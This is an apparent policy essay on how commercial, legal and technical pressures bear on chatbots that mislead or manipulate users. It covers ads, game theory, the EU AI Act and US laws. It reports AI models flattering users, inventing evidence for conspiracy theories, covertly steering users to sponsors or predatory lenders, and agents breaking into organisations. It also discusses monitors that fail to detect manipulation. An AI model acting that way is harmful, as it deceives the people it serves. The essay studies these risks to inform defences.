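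The ads OpenAI describes are much closer to the neutral placement in the book experiment than to active persuasion. If the company keeps its promises, they should do little to distort what people choose. But advertisers may want more. Neutral placement in the experiment barely beat chance, and MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) noted in August that advertising agencies had been saying they weren't seeing results from ChatGPT ads. Revenue has tripled since then, so plenty of advertisers evidently think the ads are worth buying. Still, advertisers disappointed with a box below the answer will naturally ask for something closer to it.

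Some changes already move slightly in that direction. In February OpenAI said it would show the most relevant ad first when several advertisers matched a conversation. By October a custom language model was interpreting what users wanted over several messages and running auctions for the ad slots, according to Osmundson (2026) in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced a more visual format and better tools for measuring what ads achieve. Better measurement helps honest advertisers, but it also makes it easier to see how much more a persuasive format would sell.

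The most important change may be one that OpenAI mentioned at the start, in January, when it said users might soon be able to see an ad and ask it questions before deciding whether to buy. OpenAI could still keep its promise of independent answers, because the conversation would be part of the ad. But a model would be talking to a shopper about a sponsored product, which is where persuasion was most effective in the experiment, so the rules for that conversation matter more than the label above it.

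Outsiders could fairly easily check the promise that ads don't affect answers. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says that people on the free tier can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages. A researcher could open many free accounts, turn ads off in a random half, ask every account the same shopping questions and see whether the answers favour advertisers more often when ads are on. This would catch the most obvious breach, but it would miss a company that favoured advertisers whether or not ads were on. OpenAI reported in March that ads had had no effect on its measures of consumer trust. That doesn't show whether the answers are independent, because people who don't notice steering would trust a biased answer just as much.

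### Approval as a second pull

Even a lab that sells no ads can have a commercial reason to let its chatbot become less accurate. Companies want people to like their chatbots and keep using them, and people like to hear that they are right.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Together with other changes, it said, this had weakened the signal that previously kept flattery in check. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that something was wrong with the model's behaviour, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update after trials with a small number of users suggested that people liked it.

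This case gives reasons for both optimism and pessimism about commercial incentives. Users complained loudly and OpenAI reversed the change at once, which is how a market is supposed to work. But users in the trial had preferred the flattering version, and the company followed their preference rather than its testers' doubts. OpenAI reversed the change because the flattery was so crude that people shared screenshots of it, and a less flattering version might still be in use.

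The episode also fits the earlier result that training small models for immediate user satisfaction made them more likely to mislead people with true statements. People gave mixed ratings to models that promoted conspiracy theories, which is another reason not to treat approval as a sign of accuracy.

Advertising could strengthen this incentive. A longer conversation has room for more ads, especially now that Google shows them after follow-up questions. OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent is therefore valuable but narrow, since a company could train for ratings or return visits and get much the same result.

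### Whether buyers pay for accuracy

Business customers are the main reason for optimism that labs will adopt the limits. A bank that uses a model to summarise contracts loses money when a summary is wrong, and it has staff who will notice. Unlike most shoppers, it can test several models on its own documents before buying. Mistakes in front of customers can also be expensive. Wu and colleagues recall that Air Canada had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had made up. Ordinary subscribers have some of the same power, because they pay monthly and can cancel. OpenAI says its long-term focus is on products that people and businesses find valuable enough to pay for. Its "code red", when it put the quality of ChatGPT ahead of advertising revenue, suggests that it has acted on this at least once.

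If this is right, labs that sell to businesses will make their models more accurate without being forced to, and consumers will benefit because they use the same models.

The pessimistic case starts with ChatGPT's Free and Go users, who pay little or nothing and see ads. They make up the great majority of its billion weekly users. DoNews also reported that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and was under pressure to justify a valuation of $852 billion. A company in that position has to earn more from each free user, and the book experiment suggests one way it could do so.

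Business demand for accuracy also gives labs limited reason to prevent misleading persuasion. Businesses want a model to report accurately to them, but they may not want it to be as candid with the public. The travel site in the flight tests needs correct fares and departure times, since errors would mean refunds, but it also wants customers to buy the expensive ticket. A model that never misstates a fare and always finds a reason to recommend the sponsor would serve both aims.

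Markets seem likely to reward models for avoiding false statements, but to do much less about paltering, which misleads people through a selection of true facts. Customers can screenshot a false statement, journalists can check it, and courts can read it. Paltering leaves little evidence, and the business that benefits from it is often the one paying for the model. The experiments fit this pattern to some extent, since models with a sponsor steered people while seldom stating falsehoods about flights or books.

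Schools, hospitals and public bodies buy models for people they are supposed to serve, so their interests match the public's more closely than other buyers' do. They could refuse to buy any model that conceals a sponsor or argues for false claims on request, but they would need a test to write into the contract. The flight tests would be a reasonable place to start because they are public and cost little to run.

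### When each firm waits for the other

A lab's best choice may also depend on its competitors. Suppose two firms, A and B, sell similar chatbots, and each decides whether to forbid its model from steering users for money. The payoffs below are made up, and only their order affects what each firm does.

| | B forbids steering | B allows steering |
|---|---|---|
| **A forbids steering** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 4, B gets 8 |
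| **A allows steering** | A gets 8, B gets 4 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

If B forbids steering, A does better to forbid it too (10 instead of 8), because A would otherwise be the only firm steering users and would lose customers if this became public. If B allows steering, A does better to allow it too (6 instead of 4), because if A forbade it, B could spend its extra revenue on a more generous free service, and most users couldn't tell that A's answers were more honest.

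Economists call this an assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, and both firms prefer the one in which neither steers. They may still end up in the other. If A thinks there is a probability *p* that B will forbid steering, then A should forbid it when

10*p* + 4(1 − *p*) > 8*p* + 6(1 − *p*)

which is true when *p* is above one half. Each firm has to think that the other is more likely than not to hold back. A public promise helps with this, but only as far as the other firm believes it, and a promise that outsiders can check is easier to believe.

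The situation gets worse if steering becomes more profitable. If the payoff from allowing steering rises by 3, a firm that steers alone gets 11, more than the 10 it would get by holding back, and two firms that both steer get 9 each. Allowing steering is then each firm's best choice whatever the other does, although both would earn more if neither did it. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and promises are of little use because each firm gains by breaking its own.

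Penalties for steering have the opposite effect. If exposure, lost contracts or fines lower the payoff of any firm that steers by more than 2, forbidding steering becomes each firm's best choice whatever its competitor does. A fairly small change to the original table in either direction therefore decides the outcome, which is a reason to care about modest measures such as regular outside tests of whether ads affect answers. These tests can work without catching every case, because they only have to lower the expected payoff from steering slightly.

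Real firms differ more than A and B do. A company that earns its money from subscriptions and business customers loses little revenue by forbidding steering, so it will probably forbid it whatever its competitors choose, and may advertise that it does. By the logic of the table, this should encourage competitors to forbid steering too. OpenAI went ahead with ads despite Anthropic's campaign, but it promised that they would not affect its answers, so under their stated policies neither company lets sponsors steer its chatbot.

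The shops and travel sites that build on these models have made no such promise. They compete with each other in the same way, usually on thinner margins, and few of their customers would know which company's model recommended a more expensive flight.

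## Legal and political pressure on the labs

Laws can bind companies that have made no voluntary commitments, including the shops and travel sites that build on a lab's models. Several European and American rules now have some bearing on misleading persuasion, but only the EU's rules treat manipulation of the public as a distinct danger.

| Rule | Does it cover misleading persuasion? | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Cost of a breach |
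|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Yes, if it does significant harm | Developers and deployers | A distorted decision that harms someone, or probably will | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most advanced models | Yes, on a large scale | Developers | Offering such a model in the EU | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; possible withdrawal of the model |
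| Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois | Hardly | Large developers | Risk of mass casualties or enormous losses | Fines, up to $1 million for a first violation in New York |
| State lawsuits | Yes, if a company misdescribed its product | The company sued | Misleading claims about safety, or harm to users | Whatever a court orders or the parties agree |
| White House accord | Nothing specific | Six companies | Signing it | None in law |
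| Federal procurement rules | Partly | Suppliers of language models to US agencies | A federal contract | Loss of the contract and the cost of removing the model |

### Europe's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans a short list of AI practices, beginning with harmful manipulation. The ban has applied since February 2025. The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce it on August 2, 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

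A company breaks the ban only if four conditions hold together. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain them roughly as follows:

1. The company puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour substantially, or have that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, people decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
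4. The decision does someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Deceptive techniques include presenting false or misleading information. The ban applies even if nobody intended the deception, so it also covers a model that learned to manipulate people because manipulation earned it good ratings in training. The ban usually doesn't cover ordinary errors if the developer has warned users about them and built in safeguards, though the European Commission is stricter about systems used in health, education or elections.

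The ban may also cover paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. The guidelines refer to consumer law for the meaning of a distorted decision. Under that law, the EU's highest court has held that accurate information can still mislead because of how a company presents it. A regulator who followed that reasoning could act against a chatbot even if everything it said was accurate.

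The European Commission expects developers of general-purpose chatbots, as well as deployers, to meet certain duties. Developers should build in safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse and forbid banned uses in their terms. After the four-model experiment, the developers of Claude, Grok and Gemini would struggle to argue that the promotion of conspiracy theories was unforeseeable. However, the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and courts will ultimately decide what the law requires.

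### Conspiracy theories, novels and loans

Applying the four conditions to some familiar cases gives uneven results. The answers below are judgements, since no court has ruled on anything similar.

| What the chatbot does | Deceptive technique? | Changed decision? | Significant harm? | Banned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invents evidence that the moon landing was faked | Yes | Probably not | No | No |
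| Invents evidence that a vaccine is a plot | Yes | Yes, if people refuse the vaccine | Quite likely | Probably |
| Secretly steers shoppers to sponsored novels | Probably | Yes | No | No |
| Secretly steers people in debt to a predatory lender | Probably | Yes | Yes | Probably |

The first two chatbots could use the same prompt and tactics, but the ban applies to them differently because it concerns decisions and their consequences. The experiments mostly measured beliefs. Bunking raised private belief considerably but hardly changed what people were willing to post, so a regulator would often struggle to identify a decision that the chatbot had distorted.

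Elections are a harder case. A chatbot that turns voters against a candidate with invented evidence has influenced their decision, but the resulting votes don't fit well into the main types of harm the European Commission describes, which are physical, psychological, financial and economic. The Commission treats damage to society as something that may accompany these harms. A regulator could reply that a harm is more significant when it affects many people, and that voters can't take their votes back. But because the bans carry the highest fines, the Commission also says that authorities should interpret them narrowly, which favours the company in a doubtful case.

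The book experiment provides excellent evidence that people's decisions about sponsored novels changed, but the only harm was a slightly worse novel. An older law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, fits this case better because it bans misleading practices that are likely to change an average consumer's purchase, with no threshold of significant harm. A shop could therefore comply with Article 5 of the AI Act and still break consumer law. The directive doesn't cover the moon-landing chatbot, which isn't selling anything.

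A second ban in Article 5 is relevant to the loan case. It prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely. One of the European Commission's examples is an algorithm that targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people in poor areas. A company would be taking a serious legal risk in Europe if its chatbot recommended a predatory lender to people in financial trouble, as GPT-5.1 usually did when tested. However, a regulator might still have to show that the chatbot exploited those people's situation rather than recommending the sponsor to everybody.

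The fines are large enough to affect a lab's decisions. For any company with turnover above €500 million, the percentage exceeds the fixed sum. A company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €1.4 billion under Article 5. On the assumptions used earlier, steering a million shopping conversations a day might earn about $126 million a year, so a chance of about one in ten each year of paying that maximum fine would cancel the gain. But the earnings estimate is based on steering people to novels, which the ban probably permits.

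According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for systems whose provider also built the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT, and for systems built into the largest platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most of the rest, including the travel site that builds its assistant on another company's model. The Commission adds that this depends on member states giving those authorities enough resources. The least experienced regulators may therefore end up overseeing deployers, which have made the fewest promises.

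Since August, chatbots have also had to tell people they are talking to AI. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) presents this as a way to reduce deception and manipulation. Such disclosure would have done little for participants in the persuasion experiments, who had no reason to think a person was writing to them. They needed to know which side the model had been told to take. The same rules require machine-readable marks in AI-generated content. Anthropic plans to offer a tool that detects its watermarks, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026), and OpenAI says it embeds signals of origin. Such marks might help investigators trace propaganda copied from a chatbot and posted elsewhere.

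### The Code of Practice

The AI Act separately requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning those of large-scale harm. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice that sets out one way to comply. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the chairs who led the work on its safety chapter call the Code a voluntary tool. Developers who sign it must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Harmful manipulation is one of them, alongside three that are familiar from company safety frameworks: cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

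The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines that risk as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. The Code is broader than Article 5 because it covers changed beliefs even when no decision results, and because it requires developers to act on the risk before anyone has suffered harm. It is also narrower, because it would not cover a single shop with a misleading chatbot.

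For each of the four risks, a signatory has to:

- test the model with methods that are at least state of the art;
- estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be;
- define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached;
- release the model only if the risk is acceptable with a margin for error.

Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to their models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is similar to one already found safe. This access would let outsiders measure how well a model persuades without interference from its refusals, which is now difficult.

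The Code could also improve the tests themselves. It lists adequate sample sizes and statistical power among the ways a developer can show that an evaluation is sound. Google's pre-release study of Gemini 3 Pro was probably too small to meet that standard, so the AI Office could reasonably ask for a larger one.

Twenty-six companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, had signed the EU's AI code by the start of August 2025, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* also lists Anthropic. xAI signed only the safety chapter, but that chapter contains the duties on manipulation, so all four developers in the conspiracy experiment have accepted them.

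Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, cited legal uncertainties and measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports. The Act still binds Meta, which must show compliance another way. But because Meta hasn't accepted the Code's list of four risks, it has more room to argue about whether manipulation is a risk it must address.

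Enforcement of the EU's AI Act has begun with subjects other than persuasion. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with developers as the AI Office's preferred first step. If those fail, the office can demand information, test a model, require changes, impose fines or have the model withdrawn. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

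Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the requests to the most advanced developers covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. The office has since focused on AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that broke into outside organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes these incidents as the first test of the new powers. In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

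A new regulator can reasonably start with models that have hacked real companies. But it could take a long time to get to manipulation, which rarely produces an incident that anyone can report. Uuk also describes an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, who warn that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations. Checking them for manipulation would mean running studies with human participants, which no regulator seems to have done.

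### What changed at OpenAI

OpenAI is the best test of whether the law has changed a company's conduct, because it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and agreed to the Code about three months later. It has since published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under the Code and California law. This document covers four risks, including harmful manipulation, and they match the Code's list exactly, so the law is almost certainly the reason OpenAI included manipulation.

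So far, though, manipulation has returned in little more than name. OpenAI sets out three tiers of increasing danger each for cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" because of the "nascency" of the risk. That description is odd, because the company had promised in 2023 to measure this risk. OpenAI did write tiers for loss of control, even though it calls most of them exploratory too.

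OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks before release, but says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. It argues that monitoring after release may suit manipulation better than testing beforehand. This argument is reasonable for influence operations, where the harm depends on what people do with the text, but less convincing for a chatbot that misleads its own users, because researchers can test for this before release and have done so repeatedly. The Code calls for both testing and monitoring, and it does not allow signatories to replace measurable tiers with looser criteria for the four listed risks.

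OpenAI's document appears to fall short of what the company signed. The published version is a summary, though, and the full text, which the AI Office is entitled to see, may contain more. OpenAI may also be drafting a risk tier for manipulation, since it writes that "this risk tier is subject to further research". Other companies have shown that setting one is possible: Anthropic has two tiers for manipulation and Google has a threshold.

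OpenAI addresses persuasion in the document it wrote for regulators but not in the Preparedness Framework, which it wrote to guide its own decisions and still describes as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The law has changed what OpenAI publishes, but there is little sign yet that it has changed what OpenAI measures before a release. The missing tiers could give the AI Office an easy first case on manipulation.

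### State laws and lawsuits in the US

American state laws on advanced AI mostly don't cover persuasion. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents, but it concerns catastrophic risks. In its framework, OpenAI gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident, and a chatbot could mislead millions of voters without causing harm close to that scale.

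In one partial exception, the law covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would count as theft if a person did it, including theft by deception. An AI agent that deceived people into handing over their savings might qualify, but only if one incident caused more than $1 billion in losses.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect the same day. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028. Both laws address the same kind of severe harms as California's, so they probably don't cover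 persuasion either.

These laws could still matter indirectly. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and OpenAI uses one document for both California and the EU. That document currently contains almost no commitments on manipulation, but if OpenAI added a manipulation threshold to satisfy the EU and then ignored it, California's attorney general would arguably have a case too.

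Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida did so in June, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026). They allege, among other things, that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says it has built "industry-leading" protections for different ages and wants to work with the states on policy.

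Encouraging a delusion means strengthening a false belief, so these cases are partly about misleading persuasion, even if nobody instructed the model to mislead. If the states win, labs will have a strong financial reason to train models not to go along with whatever a user believes. The states don't need a safety law that covers persuasion, because they can argue that OpenAI misled customers about its product. The same argument would apply to a company that let ads influence its answers after promising they never would.

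That makes public promises more valuable, since a company that breaks one risks more than embarrassment, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise against making them. Lawsuits work best when an identifiable victim has suffered a serious injury. A person who half-believes that the moon landing was faked has lost nothing that a court could easily compensate, and most people misled by a chatbot will never know they have a complaint.

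### Washington's accord and "truth-seeking" models

The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed an accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026. They have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). None of these steps deals specifically with persuasion. Auditors usually check whether a company follows its own rules, so Google's auditor might look at its manipulation threshold, but OpenAI has no such threshold to check. The January standards could correct this by including manipulation testing for every company.

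In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asked for them or can readily see them.

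The Office of Management and Budget turned this into instructions for agencies in December 2025 and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Suppliers must provide an acceptable use policy, model documentation, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more, such as evaluation results. A supplier that breaks the terms and fails to fix the problem can lose the contract and may have to pay for removing the model.

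Some of these rules are close to what the persuasion research supports. The exception for judgements that users can see is in effect a disclosure rule, and it is stricter about hidden instructions than OpenAI's own behaviour rules. But the rules protect only federal employees and others who use an agency's chatbot. Documents also show more about what a supplier intends than about how its model behaves, so a lab could meet every paperwork requirement with a model that invents evidence whenever a system prompt allows it.

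This order is open to the objection that a government can define truth to suit itself. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, and lists ideas such as systemic racism and unconscious bias among its objections. Those ideas are subjects of academic research and political argument, and the order gives no comparable examples from the right. A future administration could keep the wording and substitute its own examples.

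A government may choose what it buys, but labs would rather not train a separate model for each customer. If federal contracts are valuable enough, a lab may adjust the model that everyone uses to suit the officials who currently judge it. The rule would be better if the government removed the examples and published its tests in advance, so that anyone could see whether it was rewarding accuracy or agreement with officials. The tests could check whether a model invents sources and whether it treats matched questions from the left and the right the same way.

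### The free-speech objection

Opponents of regulation can make a strong case that the law should not restrict misleading persuasion by language models at all. In the US, the Constitution protects most false speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals, partly because it didn't trust the government with a general power to punish falsehood. A chatbot's answers reflect its developer's choices about what it should say, and users have an interest in hearing those answers. On this view, a law against chatbots promoting conspiracy theories would ban the expression of certain opinions through a new medium.

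Officials would also have to decide which theories to include, and they would get some wrong. In early 2021 Facebook removed posts claiming that COVID-19 was man-made, then stopped a few months later as a laboratory origin began to seem more plausible. A legal ban would have been much harder to reverse than a company's policy.

Fines make the problem worse because a company that could lose 7% of its turnover for manipulation, and nothing for refusing to answer, will make its models refuse too often. Refusals would be most common for unpopular views and subjects where the evidence is uncertain, where people most need to hear both sides.

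Another worry is that legislators in California or New York could end up deciding what chatbots tell people in Texas, because a model sold across the country has to satisfy the strictest state's law. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Complaints about inconsistent state rules were a large part of the argument for it.

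These objections are convincing against rules that ban conclusions, but much weaker against rules about disclosure, testing and deception. Governments have long punished fraud and misleading advertising without deciding which political opinions are true. A regulator could require deployers to tell users when they have instructed a model to argue for one side, and could check compliance by reading the system prompt, without judging whether that side was right. A law could also require labs to measure and publish how often their models invent evidence on request. The tests could use settled facts, such as that the moon landing happened, and leave out disputed questions, such as the origin of COVID-19.

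Courts have also not settled how far the Constitution protects a chatbot's output. In a 2025 case over the death of a teenager who had used the companion chatbot Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined, at that early stage, to hold that the output was speech.

Even disclosure rules can fail in court. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as disinformation and hate speech. The judges thought this probably forced the companies to state opinions on controversial subjects. An AI rule would be more likely to survive a challenge if it required companies to disclose only facts, such as who is paying for a recommendation or how many of a model's claims were false in a standard test.

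The rules that are easiest to defend in court may not protect people best. Labels, for example, had no clear effect on what people chose in the book experiment. Mandatory testing looks more promising because it doesn't depend on users noticing anything or require officials to decide what anyone may say. If labs had to publish how often their models make false claims, a lab with a much higher rate than a competitor's would have to explain the difference to its business customers.

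## What remains when a developer does not adopt the limits

Even if every leading lab adopted every limit, people who wanted to mislead others could still download an open-weight model and run it on a private server, where the developer's system prompts, monitoring and account bans don't apply. A published error rate might embarrass a lab that sells its model to banks, but it wouldn't deter a propagandist using a downloaded model.

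### Small models that persuade like large ones

In the UK experiments, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a good laptop, shifted people's opinions by about 6 points. The effect rose to about 9 points when a second model, trained to predict how persuasive a reply would be, chose among its drafts. That matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger and more expensive model. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could deploy highly persuasive systems and bypass the safeguards on the biggest commercial models.

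A safeguard that exists only in a hosted product protects only the people who use that product. It may deter careless or lazy misuse, but a motivated person with modest skills can bypass it.

The result is a little less alarming than it sounds. The model that chose the replies was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service on 56,283 earlier conversations with paid participants. The small model therefore depended on a commercial one, and on data that few people have. That dependence probably won't last, since open-weight models keep improving. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o also moved people's views by nearly 12 points, so the best commercial models kept a lead. Even without persuasion training, roughly 30% of the small model's claims were inaccurate, which makes its output easier to discredit, although a propagandist may not care.

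Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, offer weaker support. They had 835 people read texts on ten political questions, such as whether to keep the penny. A small Llama model retrained on persuasive writing changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than the same model trained only on conspiracy material. But GPT-4's texts changed attitudes no more than a neutral text did. Similar models have persuaded people in much larger experiments, so this test may have been bad at detecting persuasion.

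Open-weight models also rarely refuse. In a five-week student project, Begmuratov (2026) ran FAR.AI's Attempt to Persuade Eval on four of them, using 100 statements that promoted conspiracy theories. The models tried to persuade the user in 85% to 100% of cases. This was a small, partial reproduction, and three of the four leading commercial models promoted conspiracy theories about as readily. But open-weight models are harder to fix after release, because nobody can recall the copies of Llama that people have already downloaded, while Google can change Gemini for everyone at once.

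At least one propaganda operation has already switched to models it can keep using even if a lab closes its account. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* describes CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites that generates articles with its own uncensored versions of Llama 3. The security company's full report, Recorded Future (2025), identifies two versions that CopyCop probably uses, both the same size as the small model in the UK experiments.

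### Finding an audience

Most people use a few mainstream chatbots, so limits there would still govern most conversations. *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* (林, 2026) reports that ChatGPT received 55.7% of visits to generative AI websites in October 2026, Gemini 24.2% and Claude 11.5%, or 91% together. These figures leave out phone apps, and other measures give quite different results for ChatGPT. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) put its share of the AI assistant market at 46.4% in May, while EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reported that it had over 81% of web and app sessions across six chatbots in September. But all of these measures show that two or three companies have most of the users.

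A propagandist with an excellent chatbot and no visitors persuades nobody, and Hackenburg and colleagues call attention the critical bottleneck.

CopyCop's history supports this. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (June 2024) found that CopyCop's new AI-generated content had received little or no amplification on social media. By September 2025, influencers and other Russian networks were routinely spreading its stories, although the network's own methods had improved only marginally. Its language models let it produce text cheaply and without depending on the labs, but it got its readers from people who already had followers.

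A developer's small market share is less reassuring when its model is used by businesses that already have an audience. A shop, game or companion app can change the model behind its chatbot without telling anyone, and its conversations don't appear in the market-share figures. Persuasion also doesn't always need a conversation. A single message can have much of the same effect, and a persuader can post messages wherever people already are. A few thousand readers might be enough to change the result of a local election.

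### Correcting people afterwards

Some defences don't need the developer's cooperation. One is to correct people after they have been misled, and the conspiracy experiments show that this can work very well.

Everyone who had talked with a model promoting a conspiracy theory then had a second conversation, in which another model rebutted the false claims. The rebuttal cut belief by 19.2 points in the first study, with the retrained GPT-4o, and by 15.4 points in the second, with the standard GPT-4o. Participants' belief ended up 5.8 and 3.2 points lower, respectively, than before the misleading conversation.

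The fourth study suggests that the corrector doesn't have to be as advanced as the persuader. GPT-4o made all the corrections, and it reversed the effect of newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4. People who had talked with a debunking model also had a corrective conversation, and their belief stayed down, which suggests that people weren't simply agreeing with whichever model spoke last.

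Correction is much harder in ordinary life than in the experiment by Costello and colleagues. They gave the correcting model the whole transcript of the first conversation, including the persuader's secret instructions. Before the correction began, participants had to read a notice that the AI might have used false or fabricated information and confirm that they understood it. They received the correction within minutes, before they had repeated the theory to friends or built other beliefs on it.

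Someone misled by a chatbot at home gets none of this help. They don't know that they need a correction, they may not remember which claims persuaded them, and the deployer won't hand over its instructions. The notice may also have caused much of the correction's effect, since anyone who learns that a source has lied to them has a reason to discount everything it said. The experiments had no group that received only the notice, so they can't separate its effect from that of the rebuttal. They also measured belief immediately after the correction, so they don't show how long the effect lasts.

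Paltering would make correction harder still, because it leaves the correcting model few false claims to rebut.

Developers could reproduce some of the favourable conditions on their own servers. When a lab catches a deployer misleading people, it may have the transcripts and the system prompt, so it could write an accurate correction. It would still need a way to contact the users, and often only the deployer knows who they are.

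### A second model on the user's side

A faster defence is to have another model watch the conversation and warn the user as it happens. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 people. Each person made four decisions with an AI's help: which candidate to hire, which strategy to pitch to a board, which of three funds to invest in, and how much access to their files to give a coding assistant. In two of the four, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as steering the person to the fund with the highest broker's fee.

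In half of the study's conditions, people had a "warden", a second model that read the conversation after each message from the assistant and either sent the user a private note or sent nothing. It could not block anything, and it had no access to the assistant's instructions or private reasoning. The assistant was Gemini 3 Flash and the warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model.

People made the choice the adversary wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. Some people would presumably have chosen badly without any manipulation, so the first figure overstates the adversary's influence, but the difference between the two is large.

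| Decision | Fall in the adversary's success with a warden (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Investment | 45 |
| File access | 39 |
| Board pitch | 38 |
| Hiring | 19 (could be chance) |

There were only about 30 adversarial conversations per decision in each group, so the differences between decisions are uncertain, but the pattern is plausible. The warden could work out which fund had the best expected return and that a website project doesn't need access to someone's entire home folder, whereas hiring has no such answer to check. Its protection may therefore have come mainly from knowledge of the task and less from recognising manipulation. If so, it would help less with political questions, where there is often no right answer, or with an obscure conspiracy theory.

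Another experiment suggests that recognising manipulation is the hard part. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked a model with a harmful hidden goal for advice. For about half of them, after the third reply, the chat window began to label manipulative messages, highlight the relevant phrases and explain what the model's goal might be. Beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the model's goal with these labels and 15.3 points without them.

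But the labels came from the manipulator's own plan, which a real monitor would not have. A classifier given only the text had barely above-chance agreement with human annotators (a kappa of 0.01 to 0.11), and the annotators agreed only moderately with each other. The 12-point improvement is best read as what a nearly perfect detector could achieve.

Even with the labels, people rarely challenged the model directly. They asked for sources or proof in 1.1% of their messages and just continued the conversation in about 40%.

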